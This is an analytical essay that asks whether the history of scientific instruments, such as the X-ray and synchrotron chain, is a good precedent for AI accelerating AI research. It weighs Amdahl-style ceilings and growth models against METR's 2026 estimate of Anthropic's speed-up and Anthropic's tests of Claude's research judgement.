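# Where the scientific instrument feedback loop fails as a model of AI accelerating AI research

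## How instruments lead to better instruments, and why AI research looks similar

The instrument loop is the cycle in which a scientific instrument reveals something about nature that people then use to build a better instrument. For example, physicists used X-rays to study crystals, and then used crystals to measure X-rays. In recursive artificial intelligence (AI) research, AI systems do part or all of the research that produces more capable AI systems. In both cases a tool helps make its successor, so people sometimes use the history of instruments as a precedent for what AI may do to AI research.

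*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports signs from the past year that AI systems are speeding up AI research. If this process resembles the instrument loop, several centuries of records could help forecasters estimate how far and how fast it can go, but those records could badly mislead them if it differs in some important part.

The instrument loop has four steps:

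1. Someone finds a phenomenon, usually with a device that already exists.
2. Engineers build a new device on the phenomenon.
3. The new device reveals something that earlier devices could not.
4. That knowledge goes into the design of the next device.

A turn of the loop is the step from a tool to the improved tool it helped to make. Almost every turn also depends on money, materials and theory from outside the loop, and the more these contribute, the less of the progress is due to the loop.

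The definition of "instrument" also matters. Taub (2011), in *Reengaging with Instruments*, cites a dictionary definition under which an instrument mainly registers or measures a physical quantity rather than producing an effect. A thermometer fits this definition, but an X-ray tube doesn't, because it makes the rays that another device records. Crystallographers need both the source and the detector, and most of the progress in the chain below came from better sources.

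### The X-ray chain

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 with a discharge tube, a glass vessel in which physicists passed electric current through thin gas. The tube then became the first X-ray source. Robinson, in *History of Synchrotron Radiation*, a chapter of a physics handbook, lists what followed. In 1912 Max von Laue, Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping observed that crystals diffract X-rays: a crystal scatters a beam into separate directions, because rays from successive layers of atoms reinforce one another only at certain angles. In 1913 William Henry Bragg and his son Lawrence built an X-ray spectrometer on this effect. It relies on the relation

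nλ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength of the rays, d the distance between layers of atoms, θ the angle between the beam and the layers, and n a whole number. Anyone who knows d can measure λ, and anyone who knows λ can measure d. A crystal of known spacing therefore turns an unknown beam into a calibrated one, and the calibrated beam can then measure an unknown crystal. This turn took from its predecessor the X-ray tube and the rays. From outside came the crystals themselves and the older idea that their atoms sit in regular layers.

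The next turn of the loop involved particle accelerators. In the 1920s physicists began to consider the betatron as a way to make intense X-rays. A betatron uses a changing magnetic field to drive electrons round a ring and into a metal target, which emits the rays. Donald Kerst of the University of Illinois got the first one working in 1940, at 2.3 million electronvolts (MeV, a measure of particle energy). Blewett (1998), a physicist who worked at the General Electric Research Laboratory, recalls in *Synchrotron Radiation* that the company took up the betatron because it saw an interesting source of X-rays. General Electric built a 20 MeV machine with Kerst and then a 130-ton one for 100 MeV.

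Electrons also radiate when they follow a curved path, even without hitting a target. Alfred Liénard had worked this out in 1898. The radiated power is proportional to (E/mc²)⁴/R², where E is the electron's energy, mc² its rest energy and R the radius of its path, so doubling the energy multiplies the loss by sixteen. In 1944, two Soviet physicists, Dmitri Ivanenko and Isaak Pomeranchuk, calculated that this loss would limit betatrons to about 500 MeV. Blewett looked for the effect in the 100 MeV machine and found that the electrons' orbit shrank as he had predicted, but he did not detect the radiation itself.

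Then the synchrotron displaced the betatron. Edwin McMillan in the United States and Vladimir Veksler in the Soviet Union proposed it independently in 1945, as a way to keep the accelerating voltage in step with particles that grow heavier as they speed up. General Electric's team built a 70 MeV synchrotron, partly from old betatron parts, and its electron tube happened to be transparent. On 24 April 1947 a machinist, Floyd Haber, was watching the tube in a mirror for electrical sparks and saw what he took for an arc. He was seeing light from the electron beam, now called synchrotron radiation. Demand for X-rays had funded the betatron, which left the team with parts and experienced staff. But the synchrotron principle came from physicists who wanted more energetic particles, and Liénard's theory was older than any accelerator.

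For a long time afterwards, most groups that used the light had to take it from accelerators that other people had built and ran for particle or nuclear physics, an arrangement known as parasitic operation. In 1956, Diran Tomboulian and Paul Hartman got two weeks on Cornell University's synchrotron, where they confirmed that the light had the predicted spectrum and used it to make the first soft X-ray measurements. A regular research programme began only in 1961, at the US National Bureau of Standards. Interest grew after its researchers found many unknown features in the absorption spectra of noble gases.

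The storage ring, which changed this, also came from particle physics. It gives steadier and stronger light than a synchrotron because it keeps electrons circulating at a fixed energy for hours, while a synchrotron fills, accelerates and empties many times a second. Tantalus I in Wisconsin, one of the first storage rings to serve as a light source, started as a test bed for accelerator ideas. When the organisation behind it dissolved in 1967, the University of Wisconsin finished the ring for synchrotron-radiation research with money from the US Air Force. Robinson writes that a 300 MeV ring in Tokyo, which its builders began commissioning in 1974, is generally considered the first designed from the start to produce synchrotron radiation. The Daresbury Laboratory in England followed with a much larger dedicated ring, where experiments began in 1981. Earlier work on the light had given these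 projects users, evidence that the light was worth having, and an exact theory. According to Blewett, a 1949 paper by Julian Schwinger let designers predict precisely what radiation a planned source would give.

The last machine in the chain is the X-ray free-electron laser. Its central part is the undulator, a row of magnets of alternating polarity that makes an electron beam swing from side to side. The light from successive bends reinforces itself at a few wavelengths, which makes it very bright. Vitaly Ginzburg described the idea in 1947, and Hans Motz tried it on a linear accelerator at Stanford, in 1953 according to Robinson or in 1952 according to Böhm, on a Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin blog. Undulators became practical in storage rings in 1981, after Klaus Halbach and his co-workers built one from permanent magnets. Physicists then planned to send a high-energy beam from a linear accelerator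 through a very long undulator, where the light would act back on the electrons and make them radiate in step. The Linac Coherent Light Source at Stanford first produced X-ray laser light this way in April 2009. Synchrotron research had contributed the undulator and users who wanted brighter beams, and the linear accelerator already existed because particle physicists had needed it.

The chain of instruments is real, but one led to the next in different ways. An observation made with X-rays led directly to a better X-ray instrument only in 1912 and 1913. Later experiments mostly created demand for better sources, while the physics behind each new source came from accelerator design, much of it done for other purposes. Hindsight is also a problem, because a history traced backwards from today's machines will always find an unbroken line and leave out instruments that led to little. Such a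 history includes the betatron because of what came after it, although by 1945 it was no longer a viable way to reach higher energies.

### Instruments as a driver of science

Scholars were slow to treat instruments as important. According to the textbook chapter *Instruments in Science*, philosophers of science traditionally saw experiments as a source of data for testing theories and asked little about the apparatus. Science policy reflected a similar view, which Brooks (1994) calls the pipeline model in *The relationship between science and technology*. In this model, discovery comes first, followed by applied research, design and manufacture, in that order.

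Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science at Yale, objected to this order. In *The science/technology relationship, the craft of experimental science* (1984), he used "instrumentalities" to mean the laboratory methods and devices that experimenters use on nature or on their data. A new instrumentality can open a field of science and a line of technology together, so neither has to come first. Price came to this view through his work with historic instruments. According to the Society for the History of Technology's memorial, *Derek J. de Solla Price*, he looked after collections of them at Cambridge and Yale, and he credited many breakthroughs to little-known people "with brains in their fingertips".

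In *Scientific instrumentation and university research*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg (1992) treats instruments as the capital goods of research, comparable to the machines in a factory. Rosenberg (2009) traces how instruments move between disciplines, from university laboratories into industry, and from industry back to researchers. Brooks takes up an earlier version of the argument and adds the examples of ion implantation, the scanning electron microscope and synchrotron sources, which all began in basic research and ended up in industrial production.

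He also describes how an instrument moves from physics into chemistry. A few physical chemists first build their own devices and show that the method works. Manufacturers then sell models that are easier to use and more reliable, though not always more capable, and other chemists can use them without caring how they work. X-ray crystallography spread this way. Most of the benefit from an instrument therefore reaches people who will never build a better one, and that benefit can be very large even without a feedback loop.

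Price and Rosenberg make a good case that instruments often lead science. It is harder to say how often, because Brooks supports the point with striking examples, which don't establish a rate. He also qualifies it by describing science and technology as two parallel streams of knowledge, with much stronger connections within each stream than between them. The instrument loop depends on the weaker connections between the two streams.

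### AI as a method of invention

The economists Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) make a related claim about AI in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*. They argue that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, is an example of what Zvi Griliches called "the invention of a method of inventing" in his 1957 study of hybrid corn. Breeders had discovered how to cross lines of corn so that the offspring outperformed them, and they could repeat the procedure for one locality after another. Griliches used the phrase because the discovery's value lay in all the varieties it made possible.

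The three economists separate this property from breadth of use. Many research tools only make an existing procedure cheaper. The OncoMouse, a mouse engineered for cancer research, changed how a field works but has no obvious use outside biomedicine. A general-purpose technology spreads across many sectors, prompts further inventions there and keeps improving. Deep learning might be both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention, and the economists say the dynamics of that combination are poorly understood. They draw a comparison with optical lenses, which were directly useful in spectacles but had far greater consequences in microscopes and telescopes.

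They counted papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 and found that work on learning algorithms shifted rapidly towards applications after 2009, a result they call preliminary. Their leading example was the drug-discovery firm Atomwise, which used neural networks to predict which molecules would be biologically active. At the time, no drug found by such methods had reached the market. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) still use the two categories. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, they apply them to generative AI because, they argue, general-purpose technologies and new methods of invention raise productivity growth for a long time, while the effect of other innovations fades once the market is saturated.

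A method of invention does not have to be recursive, though. Hybridisation gave breeders better corn, which did not help them improve hybridisation itself. A neural network that finds drug candidates may likewise change pharmaceutical research without changing AI research. AI research becomes recursive only if AI systems are good at improving AI and the improvements make them better at it.

### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

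This prospect is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for quite different things. Cunningham and colleagues note the inconsistency and define the main ideas separately.

The weakest meaning is any feedback loop, in which a system's output today becomes an input to it tomorrow. Most technologies fit this definition, including machine tools, which toolmakers use to make other machine tools, and the X-ray chain. AI has had such loops for a long time, so a forecaster can learn very little from their presence alone.

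Full automation is a much stronger condition, in which no task in AI research needs a human. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, whose 2026 definition Cunningham and colleagues cite, reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. A laboratory could reach that point and still employ researchers, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

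Acceleration is self-sustaining when progress keeps speeding up from the loop alone, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. The test is whether the technology's growth rate rises with its level while those inputs stay fixed. Suppose a laboratory with a constant number of staff and computers doubles the performance of its systems in twelve months. If the next doublings take ten months and then eight, the acceleration is self-sustaining for as long as that pattern lasts. If they take fourteen and then seventeen, progress is slowing, even though the loop still exists and every gain still helps with the next one. If the laboratory doubled its staff and computers during this period, shorter doubling times would not be enough to show that the acceleration was self-sustaining.

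The X-ray chain cannot pass this last test, because the money and the number of people behind X-ray sources grew enormously as the sources improved. General Electric's synchrotron was a small project made partly from spare parts. By the 1990s governments were building storage rings 850 to 1,440 metres in circumference, and Daresbury alone served around 4,000 users. The record therefore shows that instrument loops exist, but not that one has ever accelerated without more money and people.

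Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues answer that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and that a bottleneck may hold the process back, meaning an input that limits the whole however fast the rest becomes. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration could also begin before full automation, while people still do some of the work, if AI speeds up enough of the rest. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

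### Four claimed differences

The case against using instruments as a precedent depends mainly on four claims about how the two loops differ. Each claim could be wrong or only partly right.

The first claim is that instruments only observe, while AI systems do some of the thinking. This assumes that observing and thinking can be cleanly separated. Francis Bacon doubted that separation in the seventeenth century. In a passage that Taub quotes, he described instruments of the understanding, which "prompt and advise it", alongside those that assist the hand. The claim would be weaker if past instruments had taken over reasoning that people once did, or if AI systems still left the hardest reasoning to people.

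A related claim is that instruments do not choose what to study. An astronomer decides where to point a telescope, but an AI system might decide which experiment to run next. Testing this claim requires finding out who actually sets the research agenda in AI laboratories, and how much scientists have chosen their questions to suit the instruments they had.

The third supposed difference is that instrument builders had to wait for lucky discoveries, while AI researchers can search for improvements systematically. Haber's sighting in 1947 involved both luck and preparation. ESRFnews (2022), the magazine of the European synchrotron in Grenoble, calls it a "chance encounter", but the theory behind the light he saw was almost fifty years old, and Blewett had already looked for it. How much of an advance came from accident and how much from preparation has to be judged case by case, in AI as well.

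Construction time only partly separates instruments from AI. Instruments have to be built out of metal and glass, while anyone can copy AI software in seconds, but AI research also runs on chips and data centres that have to be built. Nor can construction account for most of the 27 years between the first sight of synchrotron light and the Tokyo ring, because General Electric had its synchrotron running within two years of the first proposals for such a machine.

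## Aiding observation versus doing the thinking

A tool that helps with only part of the work leaves the rest as slow as before. That is why it matters to forecasters whether instruments only observe while AI systems also think. Suppose that research consists of many tasks, such as reading, choosing a question, building apparatus, measuring, calculating and writing up. A new tool makes a share s of this work k times as fast and changes nothing else. A project that used to take one year then takes (1 − s) + s/k years, so research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

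1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the steps a program must run one after another limit how much extra processors can speed it up. If a crystallographer spends 40 per cent of her time taking measurements, an X-ray source that lets her measure ten times as fast speeds up her research by a factor of 1.56. Even if measuring took no time, the factor would be only 1.67. In general, a tool that speeds up a share s of the work can't speed up the whole by more than a factor of 1/(1 − s).

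| Share of the work that the tool speeds up | Tool twice as fast | Tool 10 times as fast | Tool 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |

The ceiling also weakens a feedback loop over time. Suppose a tool covers half of the work of making its successor, and its speed at that work doubles with each turn of the loop. After the first four turns, the research as a whole runs at 1.33, 1.60, 1.78 and 1.88 times its original speed. Each doubling adds less than the one before, so the turns soon hardly get any shorter.

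If the tool covers all of the work, s equals 1 and the formula reduces to k, so doubling the tool's speed doubles the speed of research on the next tool. This is the main mathematical reason to think AI could differ from instruments. An X-ray source cannot work out the theory of a better X-ray source, but an AI system might one day do every task in AI research. Even then, progress need not accelerate, because the next doubling might take more than twice as much research as the last.

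The formula accounts only for speed, so it understates what instruments have done for science. X-ray diffraction, for example, made a new task possible rather than speeding up an old one, because nobody could have found the arrangement of atoms in a crystal by looking at it for longer.

### The ceiling in a growth model

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones put the same idea into a model of how an economy accumulates knowledge. In simplified form,

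new knowledge per year = A^φ × R

where A is the existing stock of knowledge and R is research effort, added up over all tasks. The number φ describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they make the search easier, and negative if researchers have already used up the easy discoveries.

R depends on how well one task can stand in for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law. At higher values, researchers can do more of a cheap task to make up for less of an expensive one, for instance by running many crude simulations instead of thinking hard about a single experiment. Suppose machines do a share s of the tasks and L people do the rest. As long as σ is below 1, even an unlimited number of machines can raise R only to

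L / (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0, this is the earlier ceiling, L/(1 − s). If machines do half the tasks, the ceiling is twice what people could achieve alone. With σ = 0.5 it is four times as much, and as σ approaches 1 it disappears. The ceiling can therefore disappear if machines do every task, or if more work on the tasks they do can make up for limited work on the rest.

Aghion and his co-authors connect the ceiling to the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with little productivity growth take up a rising share of an economy's costs. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth in the model can stay steady for a long time. Under the model, we should therefore expect a long history of automating research tasks without any acceleration, and that history is a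 poor guide to what would happen once machines took over the last task. L would then drop out, and research effort would grow as fast as the economy could add machines. New knowledge would make the economy richer, which would let it build more machines, and growth could explode unless new ideas became harder to find too quickly.

### Tools and toolmakers

In a series of 2008 posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI would escape the ceiling. One of their test cases was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would make it better at building tools, a strategy he called bootstrapping. His ideas spread through the computer industry, but his laboratory never pulled far ahead of everyone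 else.

Yudkowsky explained this in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* by arguing that better ways of handling documents help an engineer work but do not improve the brain that has the ideas. The brain therefore stayed the same on every turn of Engelbart's loop. An AI system that redesigned its own way of thinking would also improve the part that has the ideas. In the terms used above, s was well below 1 for Engelbart's tools, and Yudkowsky expected it to reach 1 for a self-improving AI.

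Hanson instead concluded that better tools tend to help everyone together, because most innovation consists of many small improvements by many teams, and these spread from one team to the next. He also wanted forecasters to rely on concepts that economists had already tested against past growth, and Yudkowsky's idea of recursion had not been tested that way. However, Hanson expected machines capable of human work to speed up the whole economy enormously. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether a single project could get far ahead of the others. Engelbart's story is more relevant to that question than to whether a ceiling exists.

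The computer scientist John Storrs Hall argued in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that the scientific community as a whole already learns without any visible limit, although each scientist has a poor memory and eventually dies. He was replying to sceptics in AI who called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". The sceptics had decades of failures on their side, including Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which seemed to work well and then stopped making progress. Hall described science and technology as a positive feedback loop that has followed an exponential trend, and argued that anyone who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could also build one that emulates the whole scientific community.

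François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, used the same example to reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that science already improves itself, because its discoveries give later scientists better computers, instruments and methods, yet its progress has not exploded. By his reading, exponentially growing effort has produced only roughly linear progress because of bottlenecks, the difficulty of coordinating ever more researchers, and the rising difficulty of each new discovery. Yudkowsky replied the same year that human brains had stayed much the same throughout this history, so it could not show what happens when the researchers themselves improve.

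That answers Chollet's historical argument well, because a loop with a fixed human part should level off whether or not a loop without one would explode. It is a weaker answer to the reasons Chollet gave, because harder problems and slow experiments would hold back a machine researcher too. Hall's exponential trend is also inconclusive, because funding and the number of scientists grew along with the results.

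In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked readers to think of AI in biology as a virtual biologist, not merely a way to analyse data. It would do everything a human biologist does, including designing experiments and inventing methods. He guessed that such systems could compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. By the simple formula, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to cover at least 90 per cent of the work, far more than data analysis.

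Amodei did not expect unlimited acceleration, because cell growth and clinical trials take time. He also attributed much of biology's progress to a few discoveries, many of them new techniques for measuring or altering living things. His virtual biologist would therefore be valuable partly because it could invent better instruments. His figures are guesses, and his company sells AI, but two years later the company let outsiders examine how much its own research had sped up.

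### What METR measured at Anthropic

The outsiders were METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

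METR tracked progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

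Other ways of analysing the data gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A factor of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, so the choice of method matters at least as much as statistical noise. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR got a higher number by adding newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

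The index has its own limits. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caveat that the acceleration might hold only for well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not for messier ones. Also, gaining twice as many index points in a year means twice the progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress at every level.

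The cause of the acceleration is less clear. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. New training methods are an obvious possible cause, since they can speed up progress whether people or AI invent them. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found that progress had sped up on three of four public measures, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Their trend was about two to three times as steep as that of other models.

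Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report of about 100 pages, and according to thezvi, a newsletter that quotes the public version at length, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Readers have to take the explanation for Anthropic's speed largely on trust, although the estimate of that speed is supported by published numbers and intervals.

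How Anthropic's staff used AI matters more to the comparison with instruments than the exact number. They told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people and much less through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role. McCandlish summarised METR's view by saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

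This is close to how scientists use instruments. People remain part of the process and get more done with a better tool. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence about full automation, where the ceiling would disappear. But if METR is roughly right, an assistant has helped double the pace at which its developer produces better assistants, which counts against the view that a mere tool cannot do much for its own improvement.

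### Twelve times as productive, 1.9 times as fast

Staff at Anthropic reported far larger gains for themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the company's most capable internal model said that they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The task formula shows how both numbers could be true. If AI makes a share s of the work 12 times as fast, and research as a whole goes 1.9 times as fast, then

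1 / ((1 − s) + s/12) = 1.9

and s is about 0.52. AI would be speeding up roughly half of the work. The ceiling would then be about 2.1, so even an infinitely fast assistant would add little to the present pace. A few months earlier, staff who used Claude Mythos 5 had reported gains about half as large. With s at 0.52, going from 6 times to 12 times as fast on the assisted tasks raises the overall speed only from 1.76 to 1.90, or by 8 per cent.

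The calculation illustrates the ceiling but does not estimate it, because with one equation and one unknown, some value of s will fit any pair of numbers in which the individual gain is larger than the overall one. The value of s is also sensitive to both inputs. Across METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, s ranges from 0.36 to 0.70. If AI caused only 80 per cent of the acceleration, the overall factor due to AI would be 1.72 and s would be 0.46.

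The 12 is even less reliable, because it comes from informal Slack polls and partly from interviews. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the whole company's gain. METR (2026) had already criticised a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

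People may also mean different things by "productive". In a METR (2026) survey, users of AI tools reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4 to 2 times gain in the value of their work, depending on the question. Replacing 12 with 3 gives s = 0.71 and raises the ceiling from 2.1 to 3.5.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a stricter definition, in response to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, such a gain means that a company should be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, without AI and without getting tired. The extra time would apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding. It calls even a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely.

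The two numbers in the worked example also have different baselines. Staff compared themselves with people who have no AI, while METR compared the past year with a period when Anthropic's researchers were already using AI. Because the 12 supposedly covers everything the respondents do, the slow half of the work would have to be outside their jobs, such as waiting for experiments to finish on limited computing power.

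There is also evidence against the formula's assumption of fixed proportions. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needed code and other work in a fixed ratio, then making coding instant would let researchers do twice as much of the other work. They would need only twice as much code, so an eightfold rise could not happen. Either researchers can replace some of their other work with code, or much of the new code is of little use.

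Kwa assumed that substitution explains most of the rise and estimated that each researcher's output had grown about 2.8 times, the square root of eight. This estimate barely changes for σ between 0.5 and 2. Counting lines of code is a bigger problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa accepts that AI may write longer code for the same result. If it writes 1.83 times as many lines, a figure he calls sketchy, and helps less with important code than with trivial code, the gain falls to about 2. He considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

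Overall progress speeds up less than output per researcher, because research also needs computing power. By one formula that Kwa cites, 2.8 times the output per researcher would make research as a whole 1.77 times as fast. That is close to METR's 1.9, but the agreement is weak evidence because both calculations depend on Anthropic's own data and Kwa's covers only the effect of AI on coding.

If Kwa is right that researchers can substitute code for other work, the ceiling of 2.1 is too low. With σ = 0.5 and half of the tasks sped up, the ceiling would be 4. METR's inspection also suggests a higher ceiling, since METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. METR was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

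### Instruments that infer

Some instruments have also taken over work that scientists used to do in their heads or on paper, which weakens the contrast. In X-ray crystallography, an early case, a detector records the strength of each diffracted beam but not its phase, the position of the wave within its cycle. Crystallographers need both to calculate where the atoms are, so they have to infer the structure from incomplete data. They once did the long calculations by hand, but from the mid-twentieth century they increasingly left them to computers.

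Machine learning takes this further. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, compares traditional measurement with what she calls learned measurement instruments. A traditional instrument, such as the Braggs' spectrometer, converts the raw signal into a quantity using a formula that its designers take from physics. A learned instrument gets its rule from training data instead, and may infer a physical property from an image's pixels using features that nobody has defined in physical terms.

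According to Žliobaitė, such systems take over part of the reasoning that scientists used to do to get from measurements to scientific claims. They help separate signal from noise and choose which variables deserve attention. Some also propose clusters or associations that guide the next study. She concludes that because they do this reasoning, they blur the boundary between instruments and agents, even though they have no intentions or understanding. People usually still interpret the results and decide which claims to accept.

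So some instruments do more than observe, and instruments have come to cover a larger share of research over time. But most still differ from AI in AI research because their inferences do little to improve the instruments themselves. Žliobaitė gives the example of systems for analysing medical images. Machine-learning specialists often build and test them, and doctors or biomedical researchers then adopt them, often without access to all the training data. A system that recognises tumours does a radiologist's kind of thinking, which is of little help in designing a better system. In AI research, by contrast, the system writes code and analyses experiments, which is also work its developers need done to build the next one.

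How much of that work AI has taken over depends partly on definitions. Anthropic scores its own AI research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August 2026 Claude at least collaborated in more than 90 per cent of the work. It led 26 per cent, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading meant that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. It was fully autonomous in no area that Anthropic measured. These percentages cannot be used as values of s, because they measure who does the work and not how much faster it goes. They also don't measure how important the remaining human tasks are. According to the documentation for an earlier model, which Kwa quotes, the speed-up was in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Research judgement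 includes research taste, the skill of telling which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

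## Who chooses the research questions

Researchers choose which crystal goes into an X-ray beam, but an AI system might one day decide what its own developers should study next. Choosing a research question involves several separate decisions, and a system can be good at one and poor at another.

| Decision | Example from X-ray crystallography | Example from AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Find out how haemoglobin carries oxygen | Make a model better at long tasks |
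| Forming a hypothesis | The molecule changes shape when it binds oxygen | The model fails because its training data contain few long tasks |
| Picking the next experiment | Compare crystals with and without oxygen | Retrain a small model on more long tasks |
| Deciding when to stop | Publish the structure, or give up on these crystals | Use the idea in the next big training run, or drop it |

The choice of research questions matters more as the rest of the work becomes easier. Suppose a laboratory has enough experimental compute, the computing power available for testing ideas, to run 100 experiments a month, and five of them lead to an improvement. Once the computers are always busy, AI that writes code faster can't increase the number of experiments. But if better research taste raises the number of successful experiments to ten, the laboratory improves its models twice as fast, the same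 gain it would get from doubling its experimental compute.

### Picking the next experiment

Claude already makes many of these choices in routine work. In one case Anthropic describes, a software upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with two to three days for a person. In May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding sessions, up from 26 per cent six months earlier, as judged by another Claude model.

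Anthropic also compared Claude's choices with those of its researchers. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher chose a direction that led the work off course for a while. It showed different Claude models only the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

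Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points because there were so few cases, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The 64 per cent comes from moments Anthropic picked because the researcher had chosen badly, so any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. It therefore does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

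The two results together give a rough idea of how Claude would do overall. If a share p of a researcher's moves are weak, Claude's suggestion would be better in a share

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of all cases. That is more than half only if p is above 0.68, so researchers would have to choose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The estimate is crude, because the 20 per cent covers several models and neither set includes middling moves. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion, but a researcher doesn't know at the time which of her moves is a detour. If she followed Claude whenever it disagreed with her, she would give up many good moves as well.

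Anthropic ran the second test to check whether the judge was biased, and the result at least shows that the judge doesn't always prefer Claude's answers. A more basic problem is that nobody carried out the model's suggestions, so the judge had to compare the known outcome of the researcher's choice with a guess about where the model's would have led.

### Forming a hypothesis

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write research ideas or to review them without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other researchers reviewed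 the results. Scores for the model's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas then scored higher on many of the measures.

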